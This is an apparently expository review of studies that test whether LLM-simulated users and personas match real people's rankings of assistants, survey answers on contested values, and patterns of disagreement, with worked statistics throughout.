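The measure of rank agreement is Kendall's tau. Four assistants make six pairs, and for each pair the simulated user either puts the two in the same order as the person (concordant) or in the opposite order (discordant). Then

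τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / 6

so 1 means an identical ranking and −1 a reversed one. A tau of 0.22 means that about 61% of pairs are in the right order, where guessing gives 50%. For 0.11 it is about 56%, and for 0.57 about 79%.

The third row is the self-consistency ceiling, which is the agreement between each person's ranking of the assistants and their 0 to 100 ratings in the same trial. This is a demanding standard because people gave both answers in one sitting, and a repeat a month later would probably give a lower ceiling. Still, both simulated users are far below it, even though the better one read something a developer usually doesn't have: what the real person had typed to each assistant, which may have included signs of pleasure or annoyance.

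### How the average can be right and the individuals wrong

The same simulations seem to match human rankings of the assistants' overall popularity very well. The researchers estimated a "worth" for each assistant, which reflects how likely it is to win a ranking. The worths from the simulated rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.99 when the simulated users read real conversations and 0.98 when they held their own. A high correlation is easy to reach with only four assistants, and the version that reached 0.99 put the top two in the wrong order. But a company using the simulations to check whether further training had improved its assistant would have got the right answer.

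A calculation shows how both results can hold. The reported odds imply that of 100 people, about 33 put the individual assistant first, 31 the pooled one, 20 the standard one and 16 the prompted one. Suppose a simulator assigns first choices in these proportions, but at random among the 100 people. It will match each assistant's overall popularity exactly, but name the right favourite for only about 27 people (0.33² + 0.31² + 0.20² + 0.16² ≈ 0.27). A simulator that always names the individual assistant will be right for about 33. The simulated users that held their own conversations scored 32.3%, no better than this rule.

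So a simulator needs to match only people's general tastes to get the averages right, and GPT-4o seems to do so. In both real and simulated rankings, a reply's odds of first place were 15% higher for every extra 100 characters. Sycophancy (flattery and too much agreement) and specific detail also raised the odds, each by about as much in the simulated rankings as in the real ones. The extra training had made the assistants wordier, more sycophantic and more specific, so a judge that favours these qualities would prefer them whatever persona it was given. But people were somewhat more likely to prefer an assistant that behaved like a friend, while the simulated users that held their own conversations were not.

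Position bias, by contrast, harms individual judgments more than averages. The researchers shuffled the order of the assistants, so the favourite should appear in each position 25% of the time. Among real people, the shares ranged from 23.2% to 28.6%. Simulated users that read conversations ranked the first assistant top in 33.8% of trials and the last assistant top in 15.0%. For those that held their own conversations, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. Because of the shuffling, no assistant benefited on average, but in any single trial an assistant's place in the prompt could easily outweigh anything in the profile.

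*PRISM-X* recommends that developers randomise the order, which protects a comparison between assistants from order bias. To recover one person's preference, they would also have to repeat the question in several orders and keep only the choices that stay the same, as Wen and colleagues did.

The comparison doesn't include a run of GPT-4o without a profile, so we can't say how much of the 40.1% came from the description of the person and how much from a default judgment that any reader of the four conversations might reach.

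### Conversations about values and controversy

If profiles matter more where people's values differ, the simulated users should have done better on some kinds of conversation than others. Participants could talk about anything, something that reflected their values, something controversial in their community or country, or their emotional wellbeing. The table gives estimated rank agreement for each of these four kinds. Its last column comes from a third version, in which the simulated user held its own conversations but started from the real person's opening message.

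| Conversation | Read the person's conversations | Held its own | Held its own, from the person's opening message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Values | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Controversy | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Emotional wellbeing | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

When the simulated users read real conversations, the subject made no detectable difference to how well they did. When they held their own conversations, they did significantly better on values and emotional wellbeing than on free conversation, but not on controversy. This advantage largely disappeared when they started from the person's own message. There is little sign that a profile helps more with judging replies on contested subjects than on other subjects.

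This result is about rankings of assistants and does not show whether a profile changes a model's own answers to contested questions. Two people on opposite sides of a dispute may both prefer the assistant that gives the fuller reply.

The conversations also differed in topic. When asked to raise something controversial, GPT-4o tended to choose familiar policy debates such as universal basic income or remote work. Only real people talked about abortion, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict or immigration to the UK. The researchers suggest that safety training makes the model avoid such subjects. A company that let simulated users choose the topics would therefore learn little about how its assistant handles the hardest ones.

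The simulated users also wrote less naturally than the real people in the study. On a scale from 1 to 10 for naturalness, which rewards informality, typing errors and abrupt fragments, a model grader gave real people 7.28 on average and simulated users 2.27. For repeating details from their own profile, real people averaged 1.36 and simulated users 3.62. The assistants gave the simulated users more opinionated and more sycophantic replies. The simulated users were therefore ranking somewhat different behaviour from what people had ranked, which may explain part of the drop from 0.22 to 0.11.

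### Nine facts about a person

Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4 simpler profiles from PRISM. These listed age, sex, race, country of birth, country of residence, employment, education, marital status and religion, but left out the participants' own statements of how an AI should behave. Dong and colleagues call this "persona sparsity", meaning that the available facts give little information about the choice at hand.

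Their appendix includes the comparison that *PRISM-X* lacks, between judging with and without a profile. The judge was right 68.5% of the time without a profile and 72.8% with one. The caption attributes these runs to another model, Command R+, but the scores with a profile exactly match GPT-4's. With roughly 1,000 choices, the 4.3-point gap is about two standard errors if the runs are treated as independent.

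If both runs covered the same choices, the gap implies that at least 4% of the verdicts changed. The true share may be higher, though some verdicts would have changed anyway if the same prompts had been rerun at the judge's temperature of 0.7. We also can't credit the gain to knowledge of the person, because a profile containing only the person's religion did just as well in Dong and colleagues' rerun. It seems unlikely that a person's religion is as informative as all nine facts together, so the gain probably came from having any user profile in the prompt.

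The way they selected pairs probably also kept the profile's effect small. They dropped refusals and pairs whose two replies the person had scored within 10 points of each other. This makes sense for scoring a judge against clear preferences, but it removes many close calls, where a reader's taste is most likely to decide the choice, and keeps pairs in which one reply is simply better.

The judge also rated its certainty from 1 to 100. It was highly certain about only 120 of the PRISM choices, and it got about 90% of these right, compared with 70.3% of the rest. Dong and colleagues see relying mainly on high-certainty choices as a promising way for developers to use simulated judges when no real ratings exist.

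On PRISM, however, the judge's certainty seems to depend more on the replies than on the person. When the judge knew only the person's religion, it was still highly certain about 92 choices and right on 88% of them. On survey questions about social and political opinions, its certainty did depend on what it knew about the person. Cutting the profile to religion alone reduced the highly certain answers from 480 to 10, out of about 3,000. A developer who keeps only the confident verdicts on whole replies will get higher accuracy, but mostly on pairs that would have been easy to judge without a profile.

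### Past judgments in place of a profile

If profiles give too little information, the person's judgments of other replies should work better. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators and 4,200 judgments. Some annotators compared replies from a public Anthropic dataset for helpfulness, some for harmlessness, and ten for both. They could choose either reply or "neutral". Four models, all old by now, then predicted each annotator's judgments, given between one and eight of that person's earlier ones.

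After judging, annotators also watched a replay of their session and explained their reasoning aloud. The software logged what they clicked on and how long they spent on it. The spoken explanations improved predictions, but the logs generally made them worse.

Averaged over all 64 combinations of model, information and number of examples, the simulations matched the annotator's verdict 51.0% of the time on helpfulness and 48.0% on harmlessness. The same models with no examples scored 49.6% and 45.2%, and random guessing among three options would score 33.3%. The best combination across both tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight explained examples, improved on the plain model by 5.8 points for helpfulness and 9.9 for harmlessness. He and colleagues chose this combination after seeing the results, so a fresh test would probably show smaller gains.

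Part of the improvement was specific to the annotator. Accuracy on helpfulness was 51.5% with the annotator's own examples and 47.1% on the same items with a different annotator's examples. The difference on harmlessness was about 3 points.

But the simulations did about as well as a much simpler method, in which He and colleagues always predicted each annotator's most frequent verdict. If someone chooses "neutral" on half of all pairs, this method matches them half the time without using the replies at all. Overall, the simulations scored 1.9 points lower than this method on harmlessness and 4.2 points higher on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. Much of what a simulator can learn about an annotator may therefore be how that person tends to use the scale, rather than what they value in a reply.

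He and colleagues offer a second test in the simulator's favour. On 20% to 23% of items, an annotator disagreed with the majority of the people who judged that item. A method that predicts the majority verdict gets all of these wrong, while the simulations got 36.7% of them right on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. This is weak evidence that the simulations capture something about individual annotators, since random guessing among three options would be right a third of the time.

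The annotators were not asked to judge the same pairs twice, so the highest accuracy the method could reach is unknown. Accuracy was lower for annotators who often disagreed with their colleagues, and on helpfulness it was much lower for those who often chose "neutral". Those are the annotators for whom simulation would be most useful, because a developer can already use the majority's verdict to predict people who vote with the majority.

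## Do personas change answers to contested value questions?

Personas clearly change a model's answers to contested value questions when the profile names a political position. Most models give very different answers to the same political questions when asked to answer as a far-left or far-right person. Facts such as age, country and income have weaker and less predictable effects. In the most detailed survey comparison, a profile of eight such facts barely changed how well the model matched real respondents on most questions, but many answers can change without changing the match score.

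### Steering a model towards a group

Much of the later work builds on the method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which turned 15 Pew polls into a test called OpinionQA. The test has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from guns to personal relationships, along with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The researchers gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, first with no profile and then with a profile of one group.

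They introduced the group in three ways. For a Democrat, the prompt could contain an earlier survey question about party with the answer already filled in, a short written reply to a biographical question, or an instruction to pretend to be a Democrat. They then measured the distance between the model's answers and the group's real ones, as Lutz and colleagues later did, and rescaled it so that 1 means identical answers and 0 means answers at opposite ends of the scale:

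alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

where N is the number of options. They averaged this over all the questions.

Most models' answers moved closer to a group's answers when the prompt described that group. Santurkar and colleagues call the improvements modest, and these prompts did not fix the models' poor match with groups such as people over 65.

These gains tell us something about shift as well as fidelity. Because the measure is a true distance, it obeys the triangle inequality:

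|distance(steered, group) − distance(default, group)| ≤ distance(steered, default)

The right-hand side is the shift, so a profile can't change the match with a group by more than it changes the model's answers. It can, however, change the answers a lot without changing the match. Suppose everyone in a group picks the second of four options, and a profile moves the model from the first option to the third. The model's answer has moved two steps but is still one step away from the group's, so its alignment has not improved.

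A modest gain in alignment means that the answers moved at least modestly, but they may have moved much more. The same applies to every study that reports only how well a simulated person matches a real one.

### Thirty-one survey questions

Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, used the American part of the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political attitudes. For each real respondent, they wrote a profile with up to eight facts: sex, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. Two small open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, answered 31 survey questions as that person and again with no profile. The data covered more than 70,000 pairs of respondent and question. As a further baseline, they calculated how well random guessing would do.

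They scored the answers in two ways. One score counts only exact matches with the respondent's answer. The other gives partial credit for near misses on the 22 questions whose options form a scale:

credit = 1 − |model's option − respondent's option| / (number of options − 1)

| | Exact match | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.3% | 53.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, no profile | 37.0% | 62.1% |
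| Llama-2-13B, with profile | 36.6% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, no profile | 39.1% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, with profile | 39.8% | 62.7% |

Both models did better than chance, and for neither was the overall difference between the two prompts statistically significant.

Six of the 31 questions ask about confidence in institutions: major companies, private banks, the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the World Health Organization. Three ask whether immigration increases crime, increases the risk of terrorism, or helps poor people establish new lives. Others ask whether freedom matters more than equality or security, and what people think of rule by a strong leader, by experts or by religious law. But some, such as how often someone votes in local elections or whether they worry about losing their job, are not contested value questions.

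On most of the 31 questions, the score with a profile was close to the score without one. A few questions changed much more, and those changes were bigger for Qwen than for Llama. The only one of these that Taday Morocho and colleagues discuss by name is confidence in the United Nations, on which the profiles increased exact matches for both models. Since most of the 31 questions ask for opinions and only a few changed much, many opinion questions must have changed little. It is unclear from the paper's discussion whether the other questions with large changes concern values, such as immigration, or circumstances, such as job worries.

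The United Nations question also shows that a score can understate how much a model's answers change. When given a profile, Llama matched more respondents' answers exactly, but its partial-credit score did not improve. Each new exact match raises that score, so some of Llama's other answers must have moved further from the respondents'.

Personas may also have changed answers on the questions where scores held steady. Without a profile, every respondent's prompt is the same, so the model gives nearly the same answer each time, and its score depends mostly on how popular that answer is. Suppose 40% of Americans pick one option and 35% pick another. A model that always gives the first option scores 40%. If profiles then switch a random half of its answers to the second option, it scores 37.5%, a drop of only 2.5 points.

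Taday Morocho and colleagues ran each prompt once and did not measure how much the answers vary between runs, so some of the movement could be noise, especially in small groups. Qwen's exact matches for farm owners rose from 33.6% to 39.5%, but the survey had only four farm owners, so the rise amounts to about seven answers.

The eight facts always appeared together, so the study can't show which of them changed an answer. They also bear on some questions much more directly than on others. The profile repeats what the respondent said about religion, which strongly hints at how often they attend services. It does not mention a political party, so the model has to infer the respondent's view of the United Nations from facts such as age and occupation.

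### One attribute at a time

*LLM Tropes* (Wright, Arora and colleagues, 2024) tested persona attributes one at a time. Six open models took the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic and a social axis based on their answers to 62 propositions on subjects such as marijuana and loss-making theatres. Each of the 21 personas contained a single fact, such as "a person who is far left", upper class or 65 years old. The models answered as each persona with ten wordings of the instructions that required them to choose an option and ten that let them answer freely, for a total of 156,240 responses.

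When the models had to choose an option, Wright and colleagues calculated each model's position on the two axes under each persona and used a regression to compare it with the model's position without a persona. A persona's effect counts as significant only if it is distinguishable from the variation between the different wordings.

| Attribute | Profiles | Effect on position |
|---|---|---|
| Political orientation | Far left, mainstream left, mainstream right, far right | Large, and significant in almost all cases |
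| Gender | Male, female, non-binary | Significant for almost all models, but "male" moved none of them on the economic axis |
| Class | Lower, middle, upper middle, upper | Significant for almost all models |
| Age | 18, 26, 48, 65, 81 | Not significant |
| Country | USA, Denmark, South Korea, Brazil, India | Not significant |

A political label could push Mixtral to far-left or far-right positions, and Llama 3 also moved a lot, while OLMo and Llama 2 moved much less. Wright and colleagues interpret the lack of effect from the "male" label as a sign that the models already answer economic questions from a man's point of view. This seems plausible, because other gender labels did shift answers.

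The null results for age and country are weaker evidence than they appear to be. A position on the compass combines many answers, so changes in opposite directions can partly cancel, as they might if an 81-year-old persona is stricter about marijuana and more generous about pensions. The test is about Western politics, so it may give a model little basis for distinguishing an Indian respondent from a Danish one. All six models are also old and relatively small.

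### Profiles that state a value and profiles that imply one

The political labels had the strongest effect partly because they came close to giving the answer. The Political Compass sorts people into left and right, so a profile that contains the words "far right" already gives the person's position. The model only has to match each proposition to what people on the far right usually think. If the profile gives an age or a country instead, the model has to infer the position first, and it may reasonably treat a 48-year-old as someone who could hold any view.

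As with style and taste, a profile can state a value or only imply one, and the same fact can do both. A profile of a devout Catholic comes close to stating a view on abortion but leaves the person's view on immigration open. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, models kept to value traits as well in conversation as in a survey, but this result is about stated values.

Whether simulated people disagree about values can depend on whether their profiles state a party. Suppose a researcher simulates 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans and asks whether immigration should fall. If 90% of the Republicans and 10% of the Democrats say yes, two people drawn at random will disagree about half the time. The researcher then removes the party from each profile but keeps the age and region. If the model falls back towards its default judgment and 85 of the 100 say no, two people drawn at random will disagree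 only about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.26).

In the first version, disagreement "survives" because the researcher put it in the profiles. A polling company that knows its respondents' parties can legitimately use them, and the simulation may then usefully predict how Democrats and Republicans will divide on a new question. But the result is not evidence that the model would produce the disagreement from demographic facts alone. Any claim that disagreement survives should therefore be reported with the profiles that produced it.

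It also matters who chose the stated values. In the simulations by Li and colleagues, a model filled in political affiliation and other details, so the profiles contained whatever mix of opinions the model generated. The simulated people's answers can differ from one another and still reflect the model's assumptions about the population.

### How much do demographic facts say?

Demographic facts may move answers less because they contain little information about how people answer. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* by training a model on the task instead of relying on what it already associated with each group. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 people had rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness, politeness and safety. They then trained Llama 3 8B to predict individual ratings from the text alone or from the text plus the rater's demographics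 (age, gender, race and education), the rater's ID number, or both.

For raters whose other ratings were in the training data, the four demographic facts improved predictions, but the ID number improved them much more. Most of the benefit from the facts came from raters with a rare combination, for whom the profile worked as a kind of ID. For raters the model had never seen, adding the facts to the text barely improved predictions. Orlikowski and colleagues conclude that the model learned little about how demographics relate to ratings. The raters were judging texts, and their profiles didn't include political party, so the result might not extend to political attitudes, which party predicts well.

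*LLM-as-a-Demographic* shows that models often change their answers when given demographic facts, though a cautious model would barely do so if those facts are so uninformative. The study gave 23 open models a gender, age group, race or level of education, or a pair of these, and asked them to rate how offensive, polite or intimate a text was on a five-point scale. The texts and ratings came from three of the datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues had combined. Values often affect what people find offensive, but these ratings are not survey answers about values.

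One of the texts is a crude Reddit comment whose writer hopes that courts will strike down certain laws and that old men trying to win political points will stop telling women what to do with their bodies. The table shows the probability the 70-billion-parameter Llama assigned to each rating, from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive).

| Profile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
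| None | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |
| Man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

On a five-point scale, the average rating falls from 3.5 with no profile to 2.5 when a single word identifies the persona as a man and 1.2 when it identifies the persona as a woman. The four real men and four real women who rated the comment both averaged 2.5, although the women's ratings were more spread out.

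The average shifts were much smaller than in this example. On the offensiveness task, post-trained models (those trained further to act as assistants) rated texts about 0.3 steps more offensive with a Black profile, about 0.16 steps more offensive with a woman's profile, and about 0.1 steps less offensive with a White profile. Real women's average rating was almost the same as the average for all raters, so the woman's profile shifted the models' ratings even though gender made almost no difference to real raters' averages.

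Small average effects can also hide opposite effects on different groups. When given profiles, five of the 12 post-trained models matched the described groups better, five matched them worse and two did not change, so the average effect was close to zero. But the profiles moved the models' ratings towards those of White people, men, and people with a high-school or college education, and away from those of Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. Alignment fell most for Black raters, by 0.033 on a 0-to-1 scale overall and by 0.074 for offensiveness.

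On a five-point scale, this alignment loss of 0.074 means that the distance between the models' answers and the group's grew by about 0.3 steps. By the triangle inequality, the models' answers must have shifted by at least that much on average.

By contrast, profiles improved the match for 10 of 11 models without post-training, and for every group on average. The profiles also tended to lower these models' offensiveness ratings, which had been too high, so part of the improvement came from correcting a general error rather than from representing each group.

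### From the questionnaire to the decision

A persona might change a model's answers on a questionnaire without changing its decisions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Just Style*, tested this for personality using one dimension of the Myers-Briggs test, in which "Thinking" people are supposed to decide by logic and consistency and "Feeling" people by empathy and personal values. The prompts state the preference outright. The Feeling prompt, for example, tells the model to "make decisions using empathy and personal values".

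After the questionnaire, four small models did tasks that might reveal the preference indirectly. They chose between lotteries, decided which of two machines to try after seeing a few results from each, interpreted indirect replies to questions, and recommended films in a conversation. The table gives the percentage of cases for two of the models, with no personality prompt and with each of the two prompts.

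| | Llama 3.2 3B: none | Feeling | Thinking | Qwen2.5 7B: none | Feeling | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the Feeling answer on the questionnaire | 63 | 94 | 9 | 48 | 96 | 2 |
| Chose the lottery with the more variable payoff | 54 | 23 | 23 | 75 | 38 | 43 |
| Chose the machine with fewer past results | 74 | 63 | 79 | 34 | 33 | 48 |
| Judged an indirect reply unclear | 24 | 6 | 3 | 64 | 50 | 35 |
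| Asked for more information about film tastes | 21 | 6 | 10 | 65 | 53 | 12 |

On the questionnaire, the two prompts produced nearly opposite personalities. The differences on the other tasks were smaller and depended on the model. With the lotteries, Llama became much more cautious under either prompt, so the change came from having a personality prompt, not from the personality it described. A prompt with an irrelevant profile would reveal this kind of effect. By contrast, how often Qwen asked for more information differed by 41 points between the two prompts, although that task had only 119 conversations. On the machine task, all four models chose the less-tested machine more often under the Thinking prompt than under the Feeling prompt, by 10 to 30 points.

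A personality prompt changes some decisions, but the questionnaire doesn't predict which ones or by how much. A researcher who gives a simulated voter a set of values and confirms them with a questionnaire still doesn't know whether the voter will apply them to a particular case.

Liu and colleagues also trained the models on pairs of answers in which either the Thinking or the Feeling answer was marked as better. In Llama 3.2 3B, training changed the questionnaire results less than the prompts did, but it changed some judgments far more. The Feeling version called 72% of indirect replies unclear, compared with 3% for the Thinking version. In Qwen2.5 7B the opposite happened, with training producing a gap of under 4 points and prompts a gap of about 14.

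When Liu and colleagues gave a trained model a prompt opposing its training, its behaviour still differed from the untrained model's in the same direction as before in 73.9% of 138 comparisons. They take this as evidence that underlying preferences persist. But their rule also counts a comparison as persistent when the training, or the training and prompt together, produced no shift, as in roughly a quarter of the persistent cases. The finding also concerns preferences built in by training, and none of the tasks is a contested value question. Still, it suggests that a persona prompt has to compete with tendencies the model already has.

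### When nobody takes a side

Disagreement among simulated people can also disappear because they refuse to answer or give a balanced reply. Wright and colleagues found this when they let models respond in their own words and used a second model to classify each response as agreement, disagreement, or a refusal or neutral stance. With no profile, Llama 3 tended to agree with propositions when it had to pick an option. In free text, it disagreed more often and refused or stayed neutral more often.

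To measure the gap between the two formats, they calculated the share of responses that agreed, disagreed and did neither, then took half the sum of the absolute differences:

gap = ½ × (|agree₁ − agree₂| + |disagree₁ − disagree₂| + |neither₁ − neither₂|)

where 1 and 2 are the two formats. Suppose a persona agrees with a proposition 80% of the time and disagrees 20% of the time when it has to choose. In free text, it agrees 20% of the time, disagrees 50% of the time and takes no side in the remaining 30%. The gap is then ½ × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1.

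The gap between questionnaire answers and prose responses was smallest for left-leaning personas in all six models. For Llama 3, adding the "far right" label made the gap larger than it was with no profile. A far-right persona could therefore take far-right positions on the questionnaire without defending them in prose. Some of the measured gap is error, since the model that sorted the responses was right 87% of the time, but this would not easily explain why the gap was smaller for left-leaning personas.

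The justifications varied less than the positions. Wright and colleagues found 584 recurring arguments in the free-text responses. On social questions, 32 arguments appeared under left, right, far-left and far-right personas alike, including the claim that marijuana is less harmful than other legal substances. They compared whether an argument appeared under each persona, not how often, so a far-right persona may have used some of these arguments only rarely.

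Survey methods can hide non-answers. OpinionQA leaves out the refusal option when it calculates a model's opinions. If a model gives 90% of its probability to refusing, 6% to "approve" and 4% to "disapprove", its recorded opinion is 60% approval and 40% disapproval. Santurkar and colleagues measured refusals separately for this reason, but a reader who sees only the alignment score would think the model had taken a side. Taday Morocho and colleagues told their models to return only the number of an option and discarded responses they could not match to an option. Some of those responses may have been refusals.

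Non-answers can remove a lot of disagreement. If simulated people split evenly on a question, two drawn at random will take opposite sides half the time. If half of them give a balanced reply instead and the rest still split evenly, only one pair in eight will take opposite sides (2 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.125). In open conversation, simulated users may never bring up the question at all. Those in *PRISM-X* avoided the most sensitive subjects when they could choose their own.

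## Is the simulated disagreement the one that real people have?

Simulated people usually don't disagree in the same way real people do. Their answers vary less overall, but the gaps between groups such as Democrats and Republicans are often too wide. A simulated sample can also match the real split on every question even if its members combine answers in ways that few real people would. When researchers simulated specific individuals from hours of their earlier answers, the simulated answers correlated only weakly with the real ones.

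### Right totals, wrong people

Suppose a pollster asks 100 people whether immigration should fall and whether the government should pay for everyone's healthcare. The table shows invented counts for each combination of answers, in one sample of real people and one of simulated people.

| | Healthcare: yes | Healthcare: no |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration should fall: yes | 10 real, 25 simulated | 40 real, 25 simulated |
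| Immigration should fall: no | 40 real, 25 simulated | 10 real, 25 simulated |

Half of the real people and half of the simulated people say yes to each question, so the totals match. But two real people who disagree about immigration also disagree about healthcare 68% of the time, because views on the two issues are correlated. In the simulated sample the rate is 50%, as it would be if the views were unrelated, so the simulation doesn't reproduce the opposing camps found among real people.

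Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, looked for this fault in real simulations. They took 100 questions from each of two US surveys, one on values (the World Values Survey) and one on the 2024 election (the American National Election Studies). Six models answered as people with up to eight attributes, such as age, income and, in the election survey, party. For each real person, Kumagae and Kaneko found the simulated person with the most similar set of answers, and compared how far apart the two were with how far apart real people are:

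coverage gap = distance to the nearest simulated person / distance to the nearest other real person

Both distances are 95th percentiles, so they describe the real people who are hardest to match. A second sample of real people scores about 1. A higher score means that some real people have no close simulated counterpart.

| Source of the answers | Values survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
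| Statistical model of which pairs of answers go together | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Six language models, with the totals corrected | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the real totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

Drawing each answer separately gives a sample with the right totals but no links between opinions, like the simulated one in the invented table. All six language models did worse than this method. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the two statistical methods used the real people's answers and the language models did not. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore also adjusted each model's answers until the totals on every question matched the real ones. The models then did slightly better than separate draws, so they capture something about which opinions go together, but less than a simple statistical model of pairs of answers does.

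Llama-3.3-70B and two other models simulated people who were close to typical respondents, leaving less typical ones unmatched. On the election survey, the other three models, including gpt-5.4-nano, simulated people unlike anyone in the real sample. Larger models mostly narrowed the gap between simulated and real people, but their simulated people moved towards typical respondents. Simulating more people narrowed the gap only slowly. On the values survey, three open models still scored 1.09 to 1.13 with 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, while separate draws reached 1.00.

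Existing checks can miss this fault. Kumagae and Kaneko tried one that measures whether correlations between questions match the real ones. The separately drawn answers scored 0.994, almost the same as the 0.995 from comparing one half of the real sample with the other. The check compares averages across demographic groups, so shuffling answers among the people within each group doesn't change the score.

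Models can also make opinions correlate too strongly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which simulated philosophers' answers correlated across questions more than real philosophers' answers did. In the invented table, this would put nearly all of the simulated people in the two cells that hold 40 real people each. Simulated people who disagreed on one question would usually disagree on the other too, and few would hold the mixed views that 20 of the 100 real people hold.

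### Copies of particular people

Kumagae and Kaneko compared whole samples, so their results don't show whether a simulated person answers as the individual it represents would. The largest test of that uses digital twins, which are models given a lot of data about one real person and asked to answer as that person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, started from a public dataset of Americans who had each spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions on their personality, abilities, economic preferences and demographics. They put all of a person's answers, about 128,000 characters, into GPT-4.1's prompt. Then they invited the same people back for 19 new studies, in which a total of 1,784 people took part, and gave the twins the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

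They scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy gives partial credit for near misses, as does the second score in Taday Morocho and colleagues' survey test. Correlation measures whether the twins of people who gave relatively high answers also gave relatively high answers. The table compares the full twins with simpler profiles.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
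|---|---|---|
| All of the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts, including party and ideology | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

(The model that knew nothing has a correlation above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

An accuracy of 75% is only slightly better than the 73% that a model with no profile reaches, and random answers reach 63%. On average, giving the model hundreds of answers about a person did not make it significantly more accurate than giving it 14 facts. The extra answers did improve the correlation, but only to 0.197, which is still low. If both sets of answers are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.197 means that the twins can tell which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time. The simulated users in *PRISM-X* were similarly poor at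 naming an individual's favourite assistant.

Peng and colleagues give an example of how the correlation can improve while accuracy doesn't. Two people with similar demographics rate how little control they feel they have, and answer 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic profiles might give both a 3, which is one point off for each person. Full profiles might give them 3 and 5, which is still one point off for each but puts the two in the right order. A twin built from a full profile may therefore be of some use to a company that wants to know which customers are more receptive than others, but a company that wants to know whether a given customer will say yes gets little more than the model's default judgment.

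The twins also disagreed with each other too little. Their answers had a smaller standard deviation than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 140. On average, a full twin's answer differed from the real person's by 0.252 of the scale, from that of a model with no profile by 0.175, and from that of a model with the 14 facts by 0.132. The detailed data therefore moved the model from its default judgment towards a demographic type, but not much beyond it.

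Some errors moved the whole sample in one direction. The twins were more willing than the real people to pay taxes for universal healthcare, and more accepting of algorithms that screen job applicants. On contested questions like these, a simulation can show less disagreement than real people have because it is missing people who hold one of the views.

The correlation was lower on political outcomes and on those where one answer looks more socially acceptable. It was higher on cognitive ability, people's dealings with technology, and social outcomes such as conflict and personality. Some of the studies covered consumer topics such as luxury goods and hidden fees, but none of the comparison's broad categories covered consumer choices. The results therefore support the claim that individuals' political answers are harder to simulate than their social ones, but they don't show how tastes compare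 with either.

Twins were also more accurate for people with moderate political views than for people with strong ones. We would expect this if the model pulls everyone towards a middling answer, and it means the model is worst at simulating the people most likely to disagree with others.

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek, so these results are not due to one poor choice of model. Their best set-up, GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, reached a correlation of 0.232. All of these models are now a generation or more old. The profile may also limit the result, since a conventional statistical model trained on up to 650 other people's answers to the same question stayed below 0.29.

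### Flattening and caricature in the same sample

Flattening means that simulated groups differ too little from each other, and caricature means that their differences are exaggerated. (Some researchers also use "flattening" when the people within one group are too alike.) A simulation can't do both to the same two groups on the same question. But it can exaggerate the gap between parties while shrinking the gap between age groups. It can also exaggerate the gap between two groups while making the sample as a whole too uniform, which sounds contradictory until we separate two sources of variation:

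total variance = variance within groups + variance between group averages

Suppose equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing people rate their confidence in banks from 0 to 100. These numbers are invented.

| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of each group | 45 and 55 | 40 and 60 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 20 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of the whole sample | 20.6 | 11.2 |
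| Share of the variance that politics explains | 6% | 80% |

The simulation doubles the gap between left and right, but its answers vary about half as much overall as those of real people, because everyone on the same simulated side gives nearly the same answer. Among real people, a left-winger often trusts banks more than a right-winger does, but this almost never happens in the simulation.

Bisbee and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to simulate American survey respondents, and this early simulation seems to have had both faults. According to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), the averages came close to the real survey's, but the answers varied less and some links between people's traits and their answers had the wrong sign. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) reports that the simulation also inflated partisan and racial polarization, the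 gap between how people feel about their own side and the other side, by a factor of about seven.

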